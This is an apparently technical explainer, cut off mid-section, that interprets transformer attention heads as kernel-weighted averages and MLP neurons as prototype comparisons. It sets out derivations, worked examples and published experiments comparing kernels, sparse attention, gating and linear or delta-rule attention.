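# Kernel and Prototype Interpretations of Transformer Attention and Feed-Forward Layers

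## What are kernels, prototypes and transformer layers?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in a text, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. Training sets the numbers inside both layers, so nobody decides in advance what each part of the network will compute. Some researchers describe the trained parts using two older ideas, kernels and prototypes. They describe an attention head, one of several units that run in parallel in an attention layer, as computing a weighted average whose weights come from a similarity function, or kernel. They describe a neuron in an MLP layer as comparing its input with a stored pattern, or prototype. Kernels of this sort come from statistics and prototypes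 from psychology, and both are easier to understand in those fields than inside a transformer.

### Averaging with a kernel

Suppose someone has recorded the output of an unknown function at a few inputs and wants to guess its value at a new input, the query. The nearest-neighbour method finds the stored input closest to the query and returns the output that goes with it. Averaging over several of the closest inputs is steadier, but it ignores how close each one is. E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently published a remedy in 1964, which Shalizi's notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) sets out in modern notation. Each stored output $y_i$ gets a weight $K(x, x_i)$ that depends on the query $x$ and the stored input $x_i$, and the total is divided by the sum of the weights:

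$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}$$

This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, or kernel-weighted average, and the function $K$ is a smoothing kernel. The formula requires little more than that $K$ is never negative. Shalizi also requires $K$ to be largest when its two arguments are equal, which makes it a measure of similarity in the ordinary sense.

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K(x, x_i) = \exp(-(x - x_i)^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. For example, with three stored points, a query at 2.4 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the kernel values are 0.020, 0.726 and 0.006. They add up to 0.752, so the middle point gets 0.726 / 0.752, or 97% of the weight.

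| Stored input | Stored output | Weight, σ = 0.5 | Weight, σ = 2 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 10 | 0.026 | 0.314 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.966 | 0.394 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.008 | 0.292 |
| **Estimate at 2.4** | | **20.1** | **28.5** |

The narrow bandwidth nearly reproduces the nearest neighbour's output of 20, and the wide one comes close to the plain mean of all three outputs, which is 30. The textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the nearest neighbour's output and the plain mean as the method's limits as $\sigma$ goes to zero and to infinity. Neither extreme predicts well. The course notes *Kernel Regression* show that narrow bandwidths fit noise in individual points, while wide ones flatten peaks and valleys. The notes also warn that a fixed kernel needs about a billion observations in twenty dimensions to match its accuracy with 100 observations in one.

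### The other meaning of "kernel"

Much of machine learning uses the same word for something else. In the sense that Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, adopt, a kernel is a function that equals an inner product of feature vectors:

$$k(u, v) = \langle \Phi(u), \Phi(v) \rangle$$

Here $\Phi$ turns an input into a longer, possibly infinite, list of features. For inputs of two numbers each, the kernel $k(u,v) = (u \cdot v)^2$ equals the inner product of the features $(u_1^2, \sqrt{2}\,u_1 u_2, u_2^2)$ with the same features of $v$. For $u = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 1)$, both calculations give 25, but squaring $u \cdot v$ doesn't require computing the features.

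Such a function is a reproducing kernel. Many authors call it a "Mercer kernel", although Hofmann and colleagues point out that the conditions of Mercer's theorem define a somewhat narrower class. We can test whether a function $k$ is a kernel without finding $\Phi$. It must be symmetric, and the sum $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j)$ must be at least zero for any inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and any real numbers $c_1, \ldots, c_n$. This property is called positive semi-definiteness.

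Neither kind of kernel includes the other. The inner product $u \cdot v$ is a reproducing kernel, but it can be negative, so it cannot supply the weights of an average. The function $\exp(Au \cdot Bv)$, with two different matrices $A$ and $B$, is always positive and can serve as a smoothing kernel, but swapping $u$ and $v$ generally changes its value, so it is not a reproducing kernel. The Gaussian is both, which has probably contributed a good deal to the confusion. The Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes *Extending Linear Methods with Nonlinear Features* (2022) trace the shared name to integral operators, which turn a function $f$ into a new function $\int f(u) K(x, u)\, du$. Mathematicians called $K$ the kernel, and statisticians borrowed the term separately for each purpose.

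Reproducing kernels do their work in kernel machines. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, defines these as models of the following form, with an optional nonlinear function applied to the result:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b$$

This resembles the Nadaraya–Watson formula, but it does not divide by the sum of the kernel values, and its coefficients $a_i$ are not the stored outputs. The coefficients may be negative, and a fitting procedure chooses them jointly, so each one depends on all the data. The representer theorem, which Hofmann and colleagues review, justifies this form. If the fit penalises large functions, the best-fitting function in the reproducing kernel's space, which is often infinite-dimensional, can always be written as such a sum over the training points.

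The two methods can give very different predictions from the three points in the table. A kernel machine with the narrow Gaussian and $b = 0$ fits all three outputs exactly if its coefficients are about 7.4, 19.0 and 60.0. At 2.4 it predicts 14.3, where the average gave 20.1. At a distant query such as 10, every kernel value is practically zero, so the kernel machine returns 0. The average's weights still sum to 1, and nearly all of the weight goes to the stored input 4, so the estimate is 60. A kernel machine can also predict values outside the range of its stored outputs, which an average can never do. According to the Carnegie Mellon University notes, there is no general way to convert one method into the other, because using the stored outputs as coefficients would require a kernel that changes with every other stored point, while keeping the kernel fixed would require coefficients that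 change with the query.

### Exemplars and prototypes

In both formulas the stored points are exemplars, which are single examples kept as they were seen. The term comes from a dispute in psychology over how people sort things into categories. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) sketch the dispute's history in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models*. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and others showed that natural categories lack defining features, which led researchers to propose that people compare a new item with an abstract prototype of each category. Other researchers in the same decade proposed instead that people compare the new item with the category members they remember.

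In a simple prototype model, the score for a category is the similarity between the new item and the average of the category's members. In a simple exemplar model, it is the sum of the item's similarities to every member. Suppose a category has members at 1, 2 and 6 on some scale, and similarity is $e^{-d}$ for distance $d$. The prototype is 3, a value no member has. An item at 3 scores 1.00 on the prototype model and 0.55 on the exemplar model, while an item at 1.5 scores 0.22 and 1.22 respectively. The two models therefore rank the items in opposite orders.

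Laboratory studies with simple stimuli mostly favoured exemplar models over prototype models. Battleday and colleagues then collected more than 500,000 human judgments of 10,000 photographs and compared the two kinds of model using features from image-recognition networks. They found little difference between the models in the feature spaces that best fitted people's judgments. Good predictions alone may therefore not show whether a system uses exemplars or prototypes.

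In neural networks, "prototype" has a slightly looser meaning. It is a learned pattern that represents many examples but need not be an exact average. A unit that stores a prototype responds more strongly the closer the input is to it.

### Inside a transformer block

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to make the tokens that came next in the training text more probable. To produce text, a program samples a token from the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

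Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give the full computation as pseudocode, and the equations here follow their version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with a few constant terms left out. Each token starts as a learned vector, to which the model adds another vector for its position in the text. The running vector $x_t$ at position $t$ is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

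$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \text{Attention}_t(\text{norm}(x_1), \ldots, \text{norm}(x_t))$$

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(x_t))$$

Normalisation controls the size of the vectors. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. RMSNorm, a variant that needs less computation, leaves out the mean subtraction and the shift. After the last block, the model normalises each vector once more, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

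**Attention.** Write $n_t$ for the normalised vector at position $t$. One attention head computes three vectors from it with three learned matrices: a query $q_t = W_Q n_t$, a key $k_t = W_K n_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V n_t$. It then compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at positions up to and including $t$, and averages the values:

$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad r_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s$$

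Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The restriction to $s \le t$, called the causal mask, stops the model from using the tokens it has to predict. How evenly the softmax spreads the weight depends on the size of the scores. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, scores of 0, −1 and −2 produce weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and multiplying the scores by ten puts 99.995% of the weight on the first key. Scaling up the scores therefore acts like narrowing the bandwidth of a kernel. Attention has a similar form to the Nadaraya–Watson formula, with keys in place of stored inputs and values in place of stored outputs.

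An attention layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. In most descriptions, the layer stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own output matrix and adding up the products, $\sum_h W_O^h r_t^h$. The heads in a layer therefore make separate contributions to the residual stream, and researchers can examine them one at a time.

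**The MLP layer.** This layer uses only the vector at its own position. For a normalised vector $n$ it computes

$$\text{MLP}(n) = \sum_j \phi(w_j \cdot n + b_j)\, o_j + c$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron. Its input vector $w_j$ is called its key and its output vector $o_j$ its value, by analogy with attention. These keys and values are parameters that stay fixed after training, whereas an attention head computes new ones for every text. The bias $b_j$ shifts the neuron's threshold, and $c$ is a constant vector. The function $\phi$ makes the layer nonlinear. GPT-2 uses the GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. An input of 2 gives about 1.95 and an input of −2 gives about −0.05, so the GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. An MLP layer typically has four times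 as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

Many newer models use a gated version, in which each neuron has two input vectors:

$$\text{MLP}(n) = \sum_j \phi(g_j \cdot n)\,(w_j \cdot n)\, o_j$$

The factor with $g_j$ gates the factor with $w_j$. Because $w_j \cdot n$ can be positive or negative, a gated neuron can either add or subtract its output vector at full strength. It is harder to say what single pattern such a neuron would store.

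### Three different claims

The claim that attention "is" kernel smoothing, or that neurons "are" prototypes, can mean at least three things, and evidence for one meaning often does not support the others.

A claim of form is the claim that a component's equation can be rewritten as a kernel average or as a comparison with prototypes. It can be proved or disproved with algebra. If true, it holds equally for a trained network and for one with random weights, so on its own it reveals little about what a network has learned.

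A claim of content is a claim that the learned kernel measures, or the learned prototypes store, something a person can state, such as that a certain head gives high weight to the subject of the current verb. Only study of the trained model can support such a claim, and the model's parameters are hard to interpret directly. Shalizi notes that rotating the query and key matrices together leaves every attention weight unchanged, so the individual entries of those matrices have no fixed meaning. The attention weights can also mislead, because a token can receive a large weight and still contribute nothing if its value vector is zero or if later layers do not use that vector's direction.

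The most ambitious claim is that kernels and prototypes, combined across all layers, describe what the network does from input to output. Researchers can test a description by replacing the real component with the described computation and measuring how much the model's output or prediction error changes. A description that passes this test for one attention head can still fail for all the layers together, because small errors in early layers feed into every later one.

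Interpretability researchers have reasons to want each of these. Elhage and colleagues aim to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers", much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program, and they hope this will help explain harmful behaviour and perhaps anticipate it. Even a claim of form alone can help, because a computation can be written in several equivalent ways, and the one that runs fastest is seldom the easiest to understand. A claim of content would also let a researcher trace a prediction to the stored items that matched. Domingos offers hope of doing this for entire networks by reading the weights as a blend of training examples. Safety researchers would most like a description of a whole model, but in 2021 that was a long way off. Elhage and colleagues worked mainly on models with at most two layers and no MLP layers,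 when GPT-3 had 96 layers, and they reported much less success in understanding MLPs.

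## Is an attention head a kernel-weighted average?

A softmax attention head, such as those in GPT-2, computes exactly a kernel-weighted average, provided "kernel" means a smoothing kernel. A short derivation shows this. It is harder to determine how closely the kernel resembles a Gaussian and whether the choice of kernel matters. Many layers in the newest models, however, no longer compute an average.

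### The identity

Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, obtained the identity by regrouping the terms of the attention formula. In that formula, token $s$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt d)$. The query and the keys are both linear functions of the normalised vectors $n$, so each exponential is a function of two such vectors:

$$K(n_t, n_s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{W_Q n_t \cdot W_K n_s}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

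This has the form $\exp(Au \cdot Bv)$ discussed earlier, which is a smoothing kernel but generally not a reproducing one. Write $M(t)$ for the set of positions that the causal mask leaves visible from position $t$. Substituting both into the attention formula gives

$$r_t = \sum_{s \in M(t)} \frac{K(n_t, n_s)}{\sum_{u \in M(t)} K(n_t, n_u)}\, W_V n_s$$

An attention head is a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, with the vectors $n_s$ as stored inputs and the values $W_V n_s$ as stored outputs. The kernel must include the exponential, because the raw score $q_t \cdot k_s$ can be negative.

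The causal mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials zero. This is equivalent to leaving those positions out of both sums, so the mask changes which stored points are averaged but not the kernel. The average at position n covers the first n tokens.

The mask also gives the model some information about word order. Reordering the stored points never changes a kernel average, so a head without a mask can detect order only if the vectors themselves encode position. With a mask, a token's position determines which positions can attend to it. Tsai and colleagues tested whether this could replace position vectors in a translation model. Removing the vectors from only the masked layers reduced the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, from 34.71 to 34.49. Removing them from the whole model reduced it to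 14.47. The mask alone wasn't enough in a language model, where every attention layer has one. Removing the position vectors there raised perplexity, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, from 24.28 to 30.92.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out the same identity in March 2023 and only later found the earlier paper, which he credits as apparently the first published statement of it. He derives it in the opposite direction, starting with the Nadaraya–Watson formula and choosing the same exponential kernel with two matrices to arrive at attention. In his view, the neural network researchers who introduced attention around 2015 had reinvented kernel smoothing. He adds that this does not diminish their achievement, since people who had worked on kernel methods for years never built anything comparable to a modern language model.

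Shalizi also notes that in self-attention the stored outputs are a linear function of the stored inputs. Nadaraya and Watson averaged nearby outputs to estimate an unknown function, but in a head the function is the matrix $W_V$, which the model could apply directly to the vector at the query's own position. The average is useful because it brings in information from other positions.

A kernel average with a fixed kernel requires more than positive weights that sum to one. The ratio between two tokens' weights must also depend only on the query and those two tokens, so adding another token to the text reduces every existing token's weight by the same fraction. Some of the attention variants described below do not have this property.

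### Long keys get extra weight

People who describe attention as kernel smoothing often have the Gaussian kernel in mind, which depends only on distance. The dot product is closely related to distance. Expanding $\|q - k\|^2 = \|q\|^2 - 2\,q \cdot k + \|k\|^2$ and rearranging gives

$$q \cdot k = -\tfrac12\|q-k\|^2 + \tfrac12\|q\|^2 + \tfrac12\|k\|^2$$

After division by $\sqrt d$ and exponentiation, the three terms become three factors:

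$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt d}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|q-k\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\|q\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\|k\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)$$

The first factor is a Gaussian with bandwidth $\sigma = d^{1/4}$, which is about 2.8 for a head with 64 dimensions. The second is the same for every key, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. The third varies by key, so it remains. Softmax attention is therefore a Gaussian-weighted average in which each key's weight is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the key's length. With $d = 64$, a key of length 10 gets 9.5 times the weight of a key of length 8 at the same distance from the query.

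In the following example the query is $(1, 0)$ and the scores are not divided by $\sqrt d$.

| Key | Distance from query | Score | Gaussian weight | Length factor | Attention weight |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0.09 | 90.0 | 0.84 |

The first key is identical to the query and gets 11% of the attention. The third is the farthest away and gets 84%.

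This split into distance and length also depends on a choice of units that does not affect the model. If we double every query and halve every key, the scores and attention weights stay the same, but the distances change. The query is now $(2, 0)$ and the third key is $(1.5, 0)$, so the third key becomes the nearest of the three, and the Gaussian weights become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Training fixes the products of queries and keys but not this scale, so the distance between a raw query and a raw key has no definite meaning.

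If all keys have the same length, the third factor also cancels, and attention is exactly a Gaussian average, whatever the lengths of the queries. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, in *FourierFormer*, derive attention from Gaussian regression by assuming normalised keys. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, take the same step using QKNorm, which normalises both queries and keys. Engineers adopted QKNorm because it stabilises the training of large models. A learned scale applied to each entry after normalisation can make the lengths unequal again. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, consider normalisation unnecessary because the leftover term can serve other purposes, such as encoding position. They may be right, but a head that uses the term this way does not compute a Gaussian average.

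### Swapping the kernel

If attention is a kernel average, an engineer can replace the kernel and retrain the model. Tsai and colleagues did this for German–English translation and for language modelling on Wikipedia articles. They compared four kernels, each with separate query and key matrices and in a symmetric version that used one matrix for both. They trained each model from five random starting points and reported the test result of the run that did best on validation data.

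| Kernel | BLEU, separate | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, shared |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Exponential (standard) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian (RBF) | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Plain dot product | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Training with the plain dot product as the kernel never converged. Tsai and colleagues attribute this to its negative values, which a smoothing kernel cannot have. Among the kernels that worked, using the same matrix for queries and keys lowered BLEU by at most 0.3 and raised perplexity by at most 0.34. Models of this size could evidently learn both translation and language modeling with a symmetric kernel, but that doesn't mean the kernels of ordinary trained models are symmetric.

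The Gaussian is the standard kernel without the length factor that gives long keys extra weight, so the Gaussian row shows the effect of training without that factor. It made almost no difference, but a model trained with the factor may still rely on it. Testing this would require removing the factor from a trained model and measuring how much performance drops.

Wright and Gonzalez (2021), in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, prove that dot-product attention can approximate any kernel of a very general class. They also ran a similar comparison on two translation datasets, the second much larger than the first, and kept separate query and key matrices throughout. The table gives BLEU means and standard deviations over five training runs. These scores are not comparable with those of Tsai and colleagues.

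| Kernel | German–English | English–French |
|--|--|--|
| Exponential (standard) | 30.41 ± 0.03 | 35.11 ± 0.08 |
| Gaussian (RBF) | 30.32 ± 0.22 | 35.57 ± 0.20 |
| Exponentiated intersection | 30.84 ± 0.27 | 34.51 ± 0.17 |
| Quadratic | 29.56 ± 0.19 | 34.54 ± 0.30 |
| Distance | 19.45 ± 0.16 | 28.41 ± 0.26 |

The intersection kernel adds up the smaller of the two entries in each dimension and exponentiates the total. It comes from computer vision.

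Both teams suggest that the exponential and Gaussian kernels do well because their feature spaces are infinite-dimensional, while the quadratic kernel (the squared dot product) has a finite-dimensional one. The evidence for this is weak. The intersection kernel's feature space is also infinite-dimensional, yet on the larger dataset it did no better than the quadratic kernel. A simpler explanation may be that a quadratic kernel concentrates weight on a single key less easily. For one key out of a thousand to get 99% of the weight when the others have equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by 11.5 with an exponential kernel, whereas with a quadratic kernel its dot product must be 314 times as large as theirs.

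The distance kernel, as Wright and Gonzalez define it, gives the most weight to the keys farthest from the query. It did badly at translation, but on two sentiment classification tasks it scored 76.78% and 39.44%, compared with 76.70% and 39.44% for the standard kernel. Training can apparently arrange the queries and keys so that useful tokens are far from the query. Good performance, at least on easy tasks, therefore doesn't show that a kernel measures closeness.

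### Kernels that reach zero

A softmax weight can be tiny but never zero, so in a long text thousands of irrelevant tokens may together receive a noticeable share of the weight. Several sparse alternatives to softmax give most tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves et al., 2026) shows that many of these alternatives correspond to compact kernels, which are zero beyond a certain distance and which statisticians have long used.

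The simplest case uses the Epanechnikov kernel, which is $1 - \|k - q\|^2/h^2$ within distance $h$ of the query and zero outside. If queries and keys have unit length, then $\|k-q\|^2 = 2 - 2\,k \cdot q$, so the kernel equals a constant plus a multiple of the dot product, cut off at zero. Dividing these values by their sum gives normalised ReLU attention. The weights are undefined when no key lies within distance $h$ of the query, because the sum is then zero.

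Another method, sparsemax, avoids this by using a different bandwidth for each query. It subtracts a threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining values sum to one. For scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, whereas softmax would give 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. An Epanechnikov average with a bandwidth of 1.10 gives the same weights as sparsemax, and the third key has zero weight because its distance of 1.34 exceeds the bandwidth.

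Santos and colleagues extend this to a family of kernels. Raising the Epanechnikov kernel to the power $r$ corresponds to $\alpha$-entmax with $\alpha = 1 + 1/r$. As $r$ grows, $\alpha$-entmax approaches softmax and the kernel approaches the Gaussian. Top-$k$ attention, which applies softmax only to the $k$ highest scores, corresponds to a Gaussian kernel cut off after the $k$ nearest keys.

These methods satisfy the original identity only in a looser sense. In sparsemax, the bandwidth depends on all the keys, so adding a token can change the ratio between two other tokens' weights or reduce one of them to zero. The output for any one query is still a kernel average, but no single fixed kernel produces the outputs for all queries.

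Santos and colleagues tested the kernels in Memory Mosaics, a transformer variant in which each position uses the same unit-length vector as query and key, so attention matches kernel regression exactly. On a recall task with texts 16 times longer than those in training, the cubed Epanechnikov kernel averaged 89% accuracy, compared with 68% for a Gaussian cut off at 32 neighbours. In language modelling on simple children's stories, the compact kernels with adaptive bandwidth did better in models with one and eight layers, but with twelve layers nearly all the methods reached about the same loss. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

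### What several heads compute together

One head can only return an average of its value vectors, but a layer adds up the results of several heads after multiplying each by its own output matrix. Writing $\alpha^h_{ts}$ for the weights of head $h$, the layer's output is

$$\sum_h W_O^h r_t^h = \sum_s \Big(\sum_h \alpha^h_{ts}\, W_O^h W_V^h\Big) n_s$$

The bracketed term is a matrix, and it can differ for every pair of positions. If all the heads used the same kernel, the layer would reduce to a single kernel average with one combined value matrix. With different kernels, the layer can also compute differences between tokens, which no average can do. Suppose one head puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens, a second puts 0.2 and 0.8 on them, and the output matrices give the second head's result a negative sign. The layer then computes 0.7 times the first token's vector minus 0.7 times the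 second's. Shalizi notes that averaging the heads is a special case, and that the general case allows other linear combinations of kernel smoothers but nothing beyond that.

Fokoué (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation*, treats the heads as an ensemble of estimators and proves that their combined error shrinks as their errors become less correlated. He offers this as an explanation for why trained heads specialise. But his proof assumes that all heads estimate the same quantity and that the layer averages them with positive weights that sum to one. A real output matrix does not average the heads this way, and heads that specialise in different linguistic tasks are presumably not estimating the same quantity. His rule for dividing a fixed number of dimensions among heads also assumes that the bandwidth shrinks as $d$ grows, but the bandwidth in the expansion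 above is $d^{1/4}$, which grows with $d$.

### Sinks and gates

Since softmax weights sum to one, a head must distribute all of its weight even when no earlier token is relevant. In many trained models, a large share goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Such a token is called an attention sink. Its value vector is usually small, so weight on it adds little to the output. If the sink has weight $a$ and a value of zero, the head returns $(1 - a)$ times the weighted average over the other tokens, so a head with 95% of its weight on the sink returns only 5% of that average.

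A head with an attention sink still computes a kernel-weighted average, but its largest weight goes to a token that is probably unrelated to the query. This is another reason not to assume that a large kernel value means similarity.

Some models make the sink part of the architecture. They add a learned number $b$ for each head to the denominator:

$$r_t = \frac{\sum_{s \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt d)\, v_s}{e^{b} + \sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt d)}$$

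OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from 2025 add a term $e^b$ to the softmax denominator. With scaled scores of −2, −3 and −4 and $b = 0$, the three tokens' weights add up to only 0.17. The formula is still a Nadaraya–Watson average if we include an imaginary stored point with a kernel value of $e^b$ and an output of zero. When every real token scores low, the result shrinks towards zero, much as a Gaussian kernel machine's output does far from its data.

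An output gate multiplies the finished average by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the current position:

$$r_t \leftarrow g_t \odot r_t, \qquad g_t = \text{sigmoid}(W_G n_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If the gate is a single number for the whole head, it has the same effect as adding an imaginary point to the average, with output zero and a weight that varies with the position. If each entry has its own gate, the result may not be an average of the value vectors. For example, any average of $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ has two equal entries, even if we include the zero vector, but a gate of $(1, 0)$ turns $(1.5, 1.5)$ into $(1.5, 0)$. A description of such a head has to include the gate as well as the kernel average.

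*Cubit* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists several modifications, including gated attention and sigmoid attention, that it says leave the Nadaraya–Watson core of attention in place. That description fits gated attention but not sigmoid attention, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without dividing by the sum of the weights. The weights can add up to 0.1 or to 50, so the result is not an average.

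### Fitting a regression instead

Linear attention and its descendants depart further from averaging. Wang and colleagues describe both these methods and softmax attention in one framework, test-time regression. At each token, a layer treats the keys and values up to that point as a small dataset, fits a function $m$ such that $m(k_s)$ is close to $v_s$, and outputs $m(q_t)$, where $q_t$ is the current query. Fitting $m$ doesn't change the model's own parameters.

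Softmax attention with normalised queries and keys is equivalent to fitting a constant to the values, separately for each query. The constant is the vector $c$ that minimises $\sum_s K(q, k_s)\,\|v_s - c\|^2$, where $K$ is a Gaussian kernel, and the solution is the kernel-weighted average of the values. This derivation is correct, but it applies only to the attention formula and doesn't establish whether whole models learn from examples in their prompts by kernel regression.

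Linear attention corresponds to a linear function, $m(k) = Mk$, that serves all queries. The least-squares solution is

$$M = \Big(\sum_s v_s k_s^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_s k_s k_s^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The second factor corrects for keys that overlap, but computing it takes a lot of work. Basic linear attention leaves it out and returns $\sum_s (k_s \cdot q)\, v_s$. Its weights are the plain dot products that failed in the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, except that they are not divided by their sum, so they need not add up to one. They can also be negative. (Some versions turn queries and keys into positive features first and keep the division, so they are still kernel averages.) The advantage of the basic version is that the layer needs to store only the matrix $M$, whose size does not depend on the length of the text, whereas softmax attention has to keep every key and value.

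The delta rule is a more accurate way to update $M$. When a new pair arrives, the layer checks what $M$ already returns for the new key and corrects only the error:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Wang and colleagues show that the delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error for the newest pair, with step size $\beta_t$. Suppose a text pairs the key $(1, 0)$ first with the value 5 and later with 8, and the next query is $(1, 0)$. Softmax attention returns the mean, 6.5, and linear attention returns the sum, 13. The delta rule with $\beta = 1$ returns 8, because the new value has overwritten the old one. Gated DeltaNet, a later version, also shrinks the old matrix at each step, so old pairs fade.

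In local linear attention, Zuo and colleagues keep a separate fit for each query but replace the constant with a linear function. This is a standard remedy in statistics for boundary bias, a weakness of kernel averages. If the stored inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the outputs 10, 20 and 30, no average can return more than 30 for a query at 4. A straight line fitted to the three points gives 40. That prediction is also a weighted sum of the outputs, with weights of −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3. The weights add up to one, but one is negative, so the prediction is no longer a kernel-weighted average.

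Zuo and colleagues prove that, for a function that is steep enough at the edge of the data, the local linear fit's error falls at least as fast as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$ as the number of keys $n$ grows, while the average's error falls no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$. The proof assumes that the keys are independent draws from one distribution, which tokens in a text are not. The difference between the rates is small in high dimensions. For $d = 64$, a million times more keys would reduce the first expression to 44% of its starting value and the second to 54%. The local linear fit's advantage could be larger if a head's keys vary in only a few directions.

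Cubit, the architecture that Zheng and colleagues propose, replaces the average with kernel ridge regression, which is a kernel machine. For a matrix $\mathbf K$ of kernel values between the stored points and a vector $\mathbf k(q)$ of kernel values for the query, its prediction is

$$f(q) = \mathbf k(q)^\top(\mathbf K + \lambda I)^{-1}V$$

Here the rows of $V$ are the stored values and $\lambda$ limits how closely the function fits them. Cubit differs from the textbook method in keeping separate queries and keys and adding a learned rescaling of the values. On web text, it reached a loss of 3.460 with 125 million parameters, compared with 3.496 for an ordinary transformer. With 1.3 billion parameters, the losses were 3.185 and 3.210. The advantage grew with the length of the training texts, to between 0.05 and 0.06 at 8,192 tokens. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the larger Cubit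 model averaged 51.78%, compared with 51.53% for the transformer, a difference that could easily be noise. Averaging seems to be a good way to combine tokens, but these results don't show that it is the best.

### The layers of a leading open model

About three-quarters of the attention layers in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, belong to the regression family and do not compute kernel-weighted averages. According to its model card, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers and gated multi-head latent attention in the other 24. SemiAnalysis (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention as a form of linear attention that developed out of DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, which are regression layers.

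The remaining 24 layers use multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values to save memory and then applies softmax as usual, so these layers do contain kernel averages, followed by a gate. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* place them at every fourth layer and at the last one, and list them as having no position encoding. Their kernels therefore depend only on the vectors they compare, and any information about order has to come from the mask or from what earlier layers have added to those vectors.

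Moonshot changed these layers again in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. Raschka (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the new model keeps the 69 delta-attention layers and replaces the other 24 with gated DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In this method, a small separate scoring network selects a limited number of earlier tokens for each query, and the layer applies softmax only to those. The definition by Tsai and colleagues covers this case because it allows the set $M$ to depend on the query. The 24 layers still compute an average, but over fewer tokens, and still apply a gate to the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the attention layers of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those layers still compute kernel averages.

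## Does an attention head's kernel measure similarity?

An attention head's kernel does not necessarily measure similarity, because training sets the kernel and nothing in the attention formula requires it to. By contrast, statisticians who smooth data choose a kernel that gives the most weight to the nearest points. Some trained attention heads give weight to tokens that resemble the current one, while others give it to the previous token, whatever that token is.

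### Separate queries and keys

A head's query and key matrices always act together, so we can combine them and the scaling into a single matrix, $W = W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt d$, and write the kernel as

$$K(u, v) = \exp(u^\top W v)$$

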